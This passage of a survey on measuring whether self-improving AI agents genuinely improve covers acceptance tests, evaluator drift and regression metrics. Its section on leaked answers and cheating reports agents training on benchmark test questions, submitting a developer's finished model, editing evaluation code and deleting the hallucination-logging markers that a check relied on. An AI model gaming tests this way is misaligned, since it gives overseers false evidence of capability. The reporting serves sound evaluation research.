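if it gets three independent attempts and can always recognise a correct answer. Real agents fall short of this, because their attempts tend to fail in the same places and they can't always tell which answer is right, but the effect is large enough to matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench had acquired a routine of exactly this sort. A user may be glad of such an agent and willing to pay for it. To find out whether the other edits helped, though, a tester should give the original agent the same routine.

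SICA looks better in this respect. Across all its benchmarks, version 14 averaged $2.20 and 117 seconds per problem, compared with $1.91 and 130 seconds for the original. The 15% increase in cost is unlikely to explain why the score tripled.

The search itself also uses computation. A loop that tries hundreds of programs should occasionally find a good one even if it learns nothing from the earlier ones, so the relevant comparison is with a simpler search that uses the same amount of computation. Gideoni and colleagues made this comparison for code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites promising programs to solve a given problem. One of their baselines asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in generations and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score.

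| Problems | Budget for each method | Established method | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sampling in generations matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation heuristics | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

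The competitions are a partial exception, because independent sampling did poorly there. Building on earlier programs evidently helped, but the simpler of the two ways to do it was enough. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of cost. A second run might have changed some of those results, though the overall pattern would probably hold.

The experiments also show that a difference in setup can be mistaken for a better method. ShinkaEvolve found a known bound for packing circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt was full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, rewriting the mathematical formulation so that the search covered a larger class of functions improved every method's bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. Switching between methods had made no difference.

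These results set a baseline that advocates of self-improvement should beat, but they don't refute self-improvement, because code evolution searches for a program and doesn't have to change the system that does the searching. If a coding agent edits itself 80 times, with each edit building on earlier ones, a fair comparison is the original agent making independent edits at the same total cost, with the same tests used to choose the winner. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison runs were close to this, but they cost less than half as much as the full system.

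### Leaked answers and cheating

Test answers can enter a system by accident through the training data of its underlying language model, and Zhang and colleagues consider this likely for SWE-bench. Even if two versions of an agent use the same model, the leak may distort the comparison between them, because a revised harness could score higher by drawing out more of what the model has memorised.

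Systems that choose their own training data can find the benchmark's answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents could search the web and pick any method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study used 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. A language model judge read the code and data of each run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

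In the extended evaluation, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one of the blatant cases, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA test questions, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other cases were harder to find. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, and another time trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. After repeatedly failing to train one of the base models, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own finished version of it.

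Some leaks were unintentional. The test questions for BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, sit in a public file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them, apparently without noticing that they were test questions. A score inflated by accident is just as wrong, so a check for contamination should cover the data as well as the agent's intentions. Rank and colleagues also warn that the judge may miss cases or flag innocent ones.

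An agent can also cheat by tampering with the evaluator. In an early trial of *PostTrainBench*, an agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a subtler case when Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop its agents from hallucinating tool use, for example by claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. The check for hallucinations relied on special markers that recorded tool use in the log. One evolved agent removed the logging of these markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then detected no hallucinations, and the agent received a good score without solving the problem. It could do this without knowing any answers because it had access to the code that supplied the evidence. The remedy is to keep that code out of the updater's reach and have someone read the edits behind unusually good results.

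Even after a tester finds cheating, the score depends on how the tester counts it. Suppose an old version solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, while a new one solves 38 honestly and passes another 12 by cheating. The new version scores 10 points higher than the old one if those 12 count as successes and 2 points lower if they count as failures.

METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The values differ so much because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%, and a few extra successes on the longest tasks can move that point a long way. Cheating should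 count as failure when the result is used to support a claim about ability, but reporting the result with cheating counted as failure and as success shows readers how much the scoring rule affects it.

### Fitting to the development tasks

A system can adapt to its test without breaking any rules. Each time an updater keeps an edit because it helped on the development tasks, the system moves towards whatever those tasks reward. This danger is widespread because most self-improvement loops have a narrow target. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 systems and finds that 69% improve against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or a multiple-choice answer. The paper accepts that the gains are real but calls the capability they certify "benchmark-bound".

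In *PostTrainBench*, for example, the untrained base models averaged 7.5% across the benchmarks when they received only the question, and the best agent raised this to 23.2%. But the same untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of what looked like new knowledge was probably better formatting. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30% mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. Following a format better is a real improvement, but it would be a mistake to report it as an improvement in mathematics or medicine.

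A model trained narrowly for one test can even outscore a professional product on it. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%. Google had to preserve many other abilities and the agent did not, so the higher score is weak evidence of which model is more useful overall. To detect this kind of fitting to a test, a tester needs new tasks of the same kind, and also related kinds of task if the claimed improvement is broader than the benchmark.

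A good test becomes less informative as people use it. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, present BenchRisk, a method for scoring how far users can rely on a benchmark. They examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, with 196 possible remedies. One of the five qualities they score is longevity, or how well a benchmark stays informative over time. The risk of each failure is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, which stays at 1 unless the benchmark's makers do something to lower it.

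One failure on the list is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Its severity and initial risk are both 0.8. The makers of the safety benchmark AILuminate restrict testing on demand. McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. WinoGrande, a public benchmark of commonsense reasoning, has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8. These values are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored one benchmark separately reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect), so the list of failures is probably more useful than the exact scores.

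A self-improving system causes this failure by design, because it improves by running the benchmark repeatedly. McGregor and colleagues also point out that publishing the tasks helps researchers compare and refine their methods but makes later scores less trustworthy.

### The minimum comparison

To support a claim that a later version is genuinely better than an earlier one, a team should do at least the following:

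1. Choose the later version first and stop changing it, so that the final test cannot influence the choice.
2. Test both versions on held-out tasks of the intended kind.
3. Keep the model, tools, evaluator, number of attempts and cost per task the same, or give the earlier version whatever extra computation the later one uses.
4. Run both versions several times over the same period. The earlier version then doubles as a frozen control, and any drift in a hosted service affects both.
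5. Inspect the successful attempts for cheating and count those that cheated as failures.

A team that credits its loop, and not just the final version, also needs a simple search with the same total budget.

The number of tasks needed to detect a gain depends on its size. When two versions each succeed about half the time and take separate sets of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(0.5/n). A gain of 10 points is two standard errors above zero with about 200 tasks per version, and a gain of 5 points requires about 800. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces these numbers, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

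For SICA, the most important part of this comparison was affordable. The search cost $7,000 and used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running the original agent and version 14 once each on the other 450 would have cost about $1,850 at their average cost per problem, or somewhat more if SWE-bench tasks cost more than average.

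## Deciding whether to keep an update

A self-improvement loop has to decide after each proposed change whether to keep it, so a careful comparison at the end of the run comes too late to inform those decisions. The loop usually keeps an update if the score rises on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that this decision is the loop's weak point, and that researchers have left it to an unexamined rule of thumb while putting nearly all their effort into better proposals.

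Accepting a bad update can be harder to undo than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good update loses that update and whatever would have built on it, but the updater can propose it again. A bad update, once accepted, changes the starting point of every version descended from it. Suppose a coding agent accepts an edit that shortens long error messages, and later edits adapt its instructions to the shorter messages. Removing the faulty edit twenty updates later may break whatever now depends on it.

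### When the evaluator changes

Suppose a judging model passes 70 of a system's 100 answers. Its developers tighten its instructions, and it now passes 60 of the same 100 answers. The system hasn't changed, so the 10-point fall is entirely evaluator drift. The next version of the system scores 66 under the stricter judge. Set against the old 70, that looks like a loss, but the update actually helped. If S(v, e) is the score that evaluator e gives version v, then

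S(v₂, e₂) − S(v₁, e₁) = [S(v₂, e₂) − S(v₁, e₂)] + [S(v₁, e₂) − S(v₁, e₁)],

which in this case is −4 = 6 − 10. The first bracket is the change in the system, as measured by the new judge, and the second is the drift. Drift towards leniency is the greater danger, because it can make a decline look like progress.

An evaluator is especially likely to go wrong when the agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) measured the gap between results on such tests and real performance in agents that rewrite their strategies without retraining a model. Agents could improve their scores on these tests without improving the strategy they deployed, and weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping easy tests. Asking an agent to check its work more carefully may not help, because one misunderstanding can shape both the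 code and the test. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a service writes dates with the day first will write code that reads them that way and a test that expects it.

Other loops revise the agent's skills and the grading criteria together. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of such a loop, *Who Grades the Grader?*, as evidence that graders may become more permissive without any gain in capability. *DecoEvo* (2026) measured a related failure by comparing the grading criteria that evolving systems produced with reference criteria not used in the search. It used an F1 score, which falls if the system invents criteria or misses real ones. Compared with SkillOpt, an existing method for evolving skills, F1 was 5.3 to 6.3 points lower when updates to the criteria were coupled to scores and about 12 points higher when they were decoupled. A plausible explanation is that the coupled updates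 dropped the difficult distinctions.

Freezing the evaluator would prevent drift, but it would also preserve the evaluator's faults. In *SkillCoach* (2026), revising a grading rubric raised its coverage of the key points that human annotators had listed from 71.56% to 83.70%. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) freezes only part of the evaluator, the model that checks answers against the rubric. Its loop alternates between adapting the rubric with the agent held fixed and training the agent with the rubric held fixed. One part of the training objective rewards rubrics that separate good answers from bad ones, regardless of which group scores higher, so an anchor term is needed to favor the good answers. Alternating keeps the standard stable within a round, though scores from different rounds still come from different rubrics.

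A team that revises its evaluator can make the scores comparable again in three ways:

- **Keep stable reference items.** People grade a set of answers in advance, and the evaluator regrades them after every revision. If it used to pass 30 of 50 and now passes 38, it has become more lenient, and the human grades show whether the old standard or the new one was mistaken.
- **Rescore earlier versions.** The new evaluator grades the saved answers of earlier versions, which yields the missing term S(v₁, e₂) without running the old system again. Pu and colleagues recommend this but point out that the new criteria need validation of their own.
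- **Overlap the evaluators.** The old and new evaluators both grade the next few updates. If they disagree about which version is better, someone reads the answers before the loop goes on.

The reference items are the most important of the three because rescoring and overlap show only that two standards differ. The reference set needs occasional additions, since a later version may produce kinds of answers that the original set doesn't contain.

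### When the same tasks decide many updates

Even a perfectly stable evaluator can accept useless updates if it judges enough of them. Suppose an updater proposes 100 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test by luck. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Keeping every update that raises the score is far more lenient, because a candidate exactly as good as the current version will score higher about half the time, ignoring ties.

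Reusing the same tasks is also a problem because every decision reveals something about them. For example, a system might answer a test of 100 yes-or-no questions from a list of guesses, half of them right. The updater flips one answer at a time and learns only whether the change was kept. Since a change is kept only if it raises the score, each decision reveals the right answer to one question. After 100 proposals, the system scores 100% on the test but would still get only about half of new questions right. Real updaters are less crude, but any updater that builds on earlier decisions can gradually fit its proposals to the test in the same way, even if the scores are hidden, although hiding them slows the process.

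#### PACE

ZayxShawn's method, PACE, limits the chance of error for each candidate. The current version and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and PACE ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. The remaining tasks work like a series of bets:

1. The candidate starts with a stake of 1.
2. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a task that only the current version solves multiplies it by 0.5.
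3. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better, each bet is at best fair, so a stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the tester checks the running total. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), and a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

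ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that could change only their instructions, using 40 problems to decide which edits to keep and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line. With the largest model, the usual rule kept an average of three edits per run, and 30% of them brought no real gain. In all five runs, PACE kept only the edit that removed the harmful line. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well, so most of the benefit on this easy case came from pairing and a strict threshold. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, the usual rule still kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run.

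The 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances. It also assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on earlier results from the same tasks, and a loop with a fixed test set violates that assumption. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limitations and relies on the experiments, not the theorem, to show how a whole run behaves.

#### The Statistical Gödel Machine

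Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the error over the whole run. Their method, SGM, replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a statistical test, and divides one error budget among all the tests. The procedure is as follows:

1. The updater proposes candidates and screens them on development data.
2. The system freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the form of the test.
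3. It reserves part of the error budget before it sees any results.
4. It compares the two versions on newly sampled tasks and installs the candidate only if the test passes at the reserved error level.
5. It records that share as spent, even if the candidate failed.

One way to divide a total budget δ is to give attempt k the share δ/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. The table below shows the shares for a budget of 5%. The last column shows how many tasks a candidate would have to win, with no losses, to pass an exact paired test.

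| Attempt | Calculation | Permitted error | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 2 | 5% / 6 | 0.83% | 7 |
| 3 | 5% / 12 | 0.42% | 8 |
| 10 | 5% / 110 | 0.045% | 12 |
| 100 | 5% / 10,100 | 0.0005% | 18 |

Wu and colleagues used the first two levels in a short run with an image classifier. The first candidate, trained at a lower learning rate, did better than its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 sampled images and worse on 954, so SGM installed it. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but it did better on 401 images and worse on 405, so SGM kept the existing version. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they can't test its error rate over a long run.

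SGM assumes that the system tests each candidate on new random samples drawn after freezing it. It also assumes a fixed goal and an evaluator that the updater cannot alter. If a team changes the evaluator, earlier acceptances don't count under the new standard.

#### REUSE

New test tasks are scarce, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method for loops that have only one test set. The updater can use separate development data without restriction, but it learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted on the test set. Its later proposals can therefore depend on the test set only through the sequence of past decisions. Sun and colleagues count all the sequences that could have occurred and reserve part of the error budget for every comparison in each one.

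At round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets the error level

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the total budget and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. Take α = 5%, eight candidates per round, and round 10 after two acceptances. The two acceptances could have fallen in 36 different pairs of rounds, and each could have gone to any of eight candidates, which makes 36 × 8² = 2,304 possible histories. With eight new candidates in each, there are 18,432 comparisons to cover. The permitted error is

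0.05 / (110 × 12 × 18,432) ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion.

This is less demanding than it looks, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is roughly √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n), where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 10% of tasks, the smallest detectable gain in this example is about 4.5 points with 2,000 tasks and 2 points with 10,000.

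Sun and colleagues compared acceptance rules in a loop that improved a classifier of forest cover types over 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. They repeated the search 30 times for each rule and used 50,000 untouched examples to estimate the true gains. Their Bonferroni-style rule divides the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, and their PACE-style rule is a fixed-sample stand-in for PACE. With 2,000 test examples, the results were:

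| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE did much better than the equal division, probably because it permits larger errors in the early rounds, when large gains are still available. But the rule that simply took the highest score finished with the same true gain as REUSE despite 75 false acceptances, so those mistakes seem to have done little lasting damage on this task. The case for REUSE is stronger where a single bad update can do serious harm, or where someone needs to vouch for every change.

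Its guarantee fails if the test set has influenced the system in any other way. For example, it would not hold, even in the first round, for a coding agent whose language model was trained on the test tasks.

### When the tests miss a change

An acceptance test can only catch changes that affect its tasks. Software projects already have test suites, but people wrote them before the agent began editing the code. Mutation testing is a standard way to measure how much such a suite would miss. A program introduces small artificial faults into the code, and a test "kills" a fault if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) uses the share of faults killed, the mutation score, to assess the test suites of agent harnesses.

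*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to build better test suites. Its method, TeSearch, has a language model write many suites for a piece of code and rates each by multiplying the share of lines it runs by its mutation score. TeSearch keeps the best suites of each size, shows the model which lines and faults those suites missed, and asks for improvements. At the end, it returns the smallest of the top-rated suites because the loop must run the suite on every proposed update.

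To test the result, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 revise eight modules of mini-swe-agent, a small open coding agent. Some revisions were supposed to preserve the code's behaviour. Others had similar aims, such as using fewer tokens, but contained an error that changed behaviour. For example, a revision might store the result of a function whose output varies. Two annotators checked the revisions, leaving 217 that changed behaviour and 253 that did not.

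| Test suite | Behaviour-changing revisions rejected | Harmless revisions rejected | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests | 25.3% | 0% | 5.9 seconds |
| TeSearch | 59.9% | 4.0% | 3.5 seconds |

The difference between the project's tests and TeSearch was largest in code that interprets the model's output or prepares what the model reads. In the module that parses written commands, the project's tests rejected 4% of the behaviour-changing revisions and TeSearch rejected 56%. In the main agent loop, the figures were closer, at 53% and 59%.

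This is a large improvement for a check that runs in seconds, but 40% of the faulty revisions still passed. If a loop proposes three such revisions and its suite independently catches each with a probability of 0.6, the chance of catching all three is only about 22%. The result also suggests that mutation scores overstate how well a suite catches realistic errors. On a separate set of 129 modules, TeSearch's suites caught between 92% and 98% of artificial faults not used in the search, though the comparison is rough because the modules differ. *AgentAssay* (2026) bases its guarantee on the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complex ones, and TeSearch's results are a reason to treat that assumption with caution.

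Code tests also don't cover updates to an agent's instructions. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) extends the use of artificial faults to such updates. Its seven faults for an airline service agent include deleting the 24-hour cancellation rule, removing the cancellation tool, and reversing a rule so that the agent always transfers the customer to a person. A team can plant such faults in its own agent and count how many its acceptance test detects.

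A test suite built from existing behaviour treats that behaviour as correct, so it suits edits meant to make the code faster or tidier. If an update is supposed to change what the agent does, the suite may reject the intended change. Someone then has to revise the tests, which changes the evaluator.

### Requiring old tasks to stay solved

An acceptance rule can also protect earlier abilities directly. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2011, invents new problems for itself and accepts an update only if the updated system solves a new problem and can still solve all the earlier ones. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 variant that limits how much an update may reduce each tested skill.

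A strict rule that rejects an update if the agent fails any task it previously solved works well for programs that always give the same answer, but poorly for language models. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 old tasks with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. Even if an update changes nothing, the chance that the agent solves all 100 again is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the rule would reject a harmless update about 87% of the time. The rule also requires more testing as the task list grows. If each accepted update adds one task and the system retests the whole list every time, 100 acceptances require 5,050 task runs, not counting rejected updates.

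Limiting how much each update may lose avoids most of these false alarms but allows a slow decline. If each update may lose one point against its predecessor, twenty updates may lose twenty points without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction models that calls this process "bio-creep". The remedy is to measure losses against a fixed earlier version or the best version so far, though both comparisons miss losses in untested skills.

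### The cost of strictness

A test can avoid false acceptances by rejecting every update, so a low error rate is useful only if the test still accepts good updates. Updates with large gains usually pass. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it gained about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them. The usual rule captured all 18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful.

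Small gains are much less likely to be accepted. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version, with at most 512 comparisons. At an error level of 5%, their test accepts it 29% of the time. At the level SGM allows on its tenth attempt, their test accepts it less than 5% of the time, and no test could accept it more than about 15% of the time. If each attempt can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the system will eventually stop accepting updates altogether as the error level shrinks. Resetting the error budget would allow it to accept updates again, but the original guarantee would no longer hold.

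The extra protection doesn't always help much either. In simulated runs, Wu and colleagues found that SGM made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for separate tests at the 5% level. But nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of updates with no effect, and it accepted fewer useful updates. In an experiment on settings for a numerical program, a quick screening test made false acceptances in 76.5% of runs, while SGM made none. SGM also raised final performance from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons. Separate 5% tests achieved the same results with slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

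The benchmarks that coding agents use are often too small for the strictest rules. SICA's search scored each new version on 50 SWE-bench tasks, one candidate at a time. Under REUSE, with half of each error allowance assigned to the acceptance test, a candidate at round 10 after two acceptances would have to solve at least 21 tasks that the current version fails, and fail none that it solves. That would require an improvement of at least 42 points from one edit, which is unrealistic.

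A self-improvement loop that keeps an archive of versions can avoid part of this dilemma. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept edits that at first lowered the score. Archiving a doubtful version affects only the versions built from it, whereas deploying it affects every user. A team can therefore use a lenient test to decide which versions the search may build on, and reserve the more demanding test for versions it intends to deploy.

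## What counts as a regression and how to count it

An acceptance rule can protect earlier abilities only if the team has decided what counts as losing one. In software, a regression is a decline in performance after an update. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They pointed out that a new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward to the photo's owner, even if the updated software makes fewer mistakes overall.

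A regression occurs when an update makes a self-improving system less reliable at something it used to do reliably and is still supposed to do. More precisely, let pᵢ(v) be the chance that version v succeeds at task i, with the tools, budget and evaluator held fixed. An update causes a regression on task i if pᵢ was above a threshold, say 90%, before the update and is lower by more than a set margin after it. The team has to choose the threshold and the margin before testing.

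### Other explanations for a lost task

A task that the old version passed and the new one fails is not necessarily a regression. There are four other explanations to check:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Run both versions on the task several more times |
| A changed task | Run the earlier version on the task in its present form |
| A changed evaluator | Grade saved answers from both versions with the same evaluator |
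| An intended trade-off | Look up what the team had agreed to give up before the update |

An agent that books flights may start to fail because an airline has redesigned its website. If the earlier version fails on the new site too, the update did not cause the failure. A task can also get harder without any visible change. When a classifier learns new categories, each old picture becomes harder to label because there are more wrong answers to choose from. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) criticises a common measure of forgetting for ignoring this added difficulty.

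An intended trade-off doesn't count as a regression if the team agreed to the loss, and set a limit on it, before seeing the results. Without that condition, anyone could relabel an unwelcome result as a trade-off. The loss is still real, so the team should report it.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent could once read an obsolete spreadsheet format, and nobody has asked it to for a year. Losing that skill is a regression if the format is still on the list of things the agent should handle, though probably a minor one. Low use is weak evidence that a skill doesn't matter, because people rarely restore backups but still need them. The loss may also be an accident. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes how updates to an agent's memory can push out memories that older tasks relied on. One argument against counting the loss is that a system that may never drop anything will fill up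 with old tools and notes, but a team that no longer wants the skill can take the format off the list before the update.

A correct new refusal should count as an improvement. If version 1 writes a phishing email on request and version 2 refuses, a test that rewards completed requests will record a loss. That scoring is wrong, because the system was never supposed to write the email. Once the team corrects the expected answer and rescores both versions, the loss becomes a gain. But if version 2 also refuses to explain how to recognise phishing, that is a regression, so the test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

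If version 2 still solves a task but takes eight minutes instead of two, it fails under a five-minute limit and appears unchanged under a ten-minute one. It is better to record time and cost separately, each with its own margin. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, tracks execution cost alongside success over a sequence of tasks.

An ability can also survive an update but stop appearing in normal use. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that a model with extra training on code might answer a question about a US president and then carry on with code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. This is still a regression for users, who don't normally supply worked examples. A better prompt may restore a dormant ability but probably not lost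 knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) tests for the two separately, and found that further training affected robustness and default behaviour the most.

### Counting losses between two versions

Suppose version 1 of an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and version 2 solves 66. Comparing the results task by task gives:

| | Version 2 solves | Version 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 solves | 48 | 12 | 60 |
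| Version 1 fails | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The net gain is 18 − 12 = 6 points. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts newly solved and newly lost tasks separately, because gains can offset losses in a single total.

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

NFR = tasks lost / all tasks = 12 / 100 = 12%.

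Someone who relied on version 1 may care more about the share of tasks it solved that now fail, which is 12 / 60 = 20%. Both figures are correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

The negative flip rate can make a very accurate new version look safer than it is. Every lost task is also an error by the new version, so the rate can't exceed the new version's error rate, even if all its errors are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the losses by the new version's errors. Here that gives 12 / 34, so about 35% of version 2's failures are on tasks that version 1 solved. Yan and colleagues instead compare the rate with what two unrelated systems with the same scores would produce:

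relative NFR = 0.12 / (0.60 × 0.34) ≈ 59%.

Some losses are likely even when accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both scored 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one classifier with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

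#### The paired test

An exact form of McNemar's test (1947) measures the evidence for a net change. Like PACE, it ignores the tasks on which the two versions agree, 70 in this case. If the update made no difference to the overall success rate, each of the other 30 tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would then occur with probability p ≈ 0.36, so the 6-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), 8 gains and 1 loss among 20 tasks give p ≈ 0.04.

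Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version that tests only for decline. For the 100 tasks it gives p ≈ 0.90, which is no evidence of a net decline. The agent may still have lost something, because the test compares the number of losses with the number of gains and would give the same result if all 12 losses and all 18 gains were real.

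#### Losses due to chance

A system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kübler and colleagues ran one language model twice on 25,282 test questions with the same command, and about 1.3% of the results changed. Changing the hardware or software running the model raised the figure to as much as 2.8%.

A total can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. On the second run, it no longer rejected four of the original nine and rejected three it had previously accepted. On another set of 20 flawed items, 19 verdicts matched, so the amount of variation can differ greatly between sets of tasks.

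Suppose, then, that version 1 always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves 20, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 40. Its expected score is 60. If it took the test twice without any update, the expected number of losses would be

40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10,

and the expected number of gains would also be 10. The 12 observed losses are only two more than that, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so most of them may be chance. The 18 gains are harder to explain. An unchanged system would produce 30 or more changed results only about once in 900 comparisons, so the update probably did something, and more likely for the better. The paired test can't detect this because it doesn't take into account how many results normally change.

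In practice nobody knows beforehand which tasks are coin-flips, but a frozen control shows how many losses to expect without an update. For multiple-choice questions, Harmon and colleagues estimate the losses due to guessing from the scores alone. If the 100 tasks were questions with four options, the estimate would be

(0.40 / 3) × 0.34 ≈ 4.5%,

or between four and five of the 12 losses. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, so it would miss much of the variation in an agent that half-understands a task. Nor is it safe to dismiss lost tasks as borderline cases. *ELODI* (2022) notes that they typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence.

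To find out which losses are real, a tester can run both versions ten more times on each of the 12 tasks, or 240 runs in total. The original results shouldn't be included, because the tester used them to pick the tasks. A version that solves a task half the time has only about a 1% chance of solving it at least nine times in ten, so the new runs separate reliable successes from lucky ones fairly well. If version 1 solves a task ten times out of ten and version 2 solves it twice, that is a regression whatever the paired test found.

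This procedure will still miss some losses. If version 2 solves a task 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs, and the tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If version 1 always solved a task and version 2 solves it half the time, version 2 has an even chance of solving it in the first comparison, and the task would then not be on the list of 12. To catch such cases, the tester has to rerun all 60 tasks that version 1 solved.

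### Measuring losses over several versions

For a longer series of versions, researchers borrow measures from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a model on every task after each stage and put the scores in a grid. Suppose that the 100 tasks above are coding tasks, that version 1 had just finished learning to code, and that later updates teach the agent office work, which has its own 100 tasks:

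| Score (%) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 66 | 58 | 63 |
| Office work | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Average | 40 | 48 | 51.5 | 59 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced backward transfer, the final score on an earlier task minus the score just after the model learned it, averaged over every task but the last. If a(t, j) is the score on task j after stage t, and the model learns one of T tasks at each stage, then

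BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

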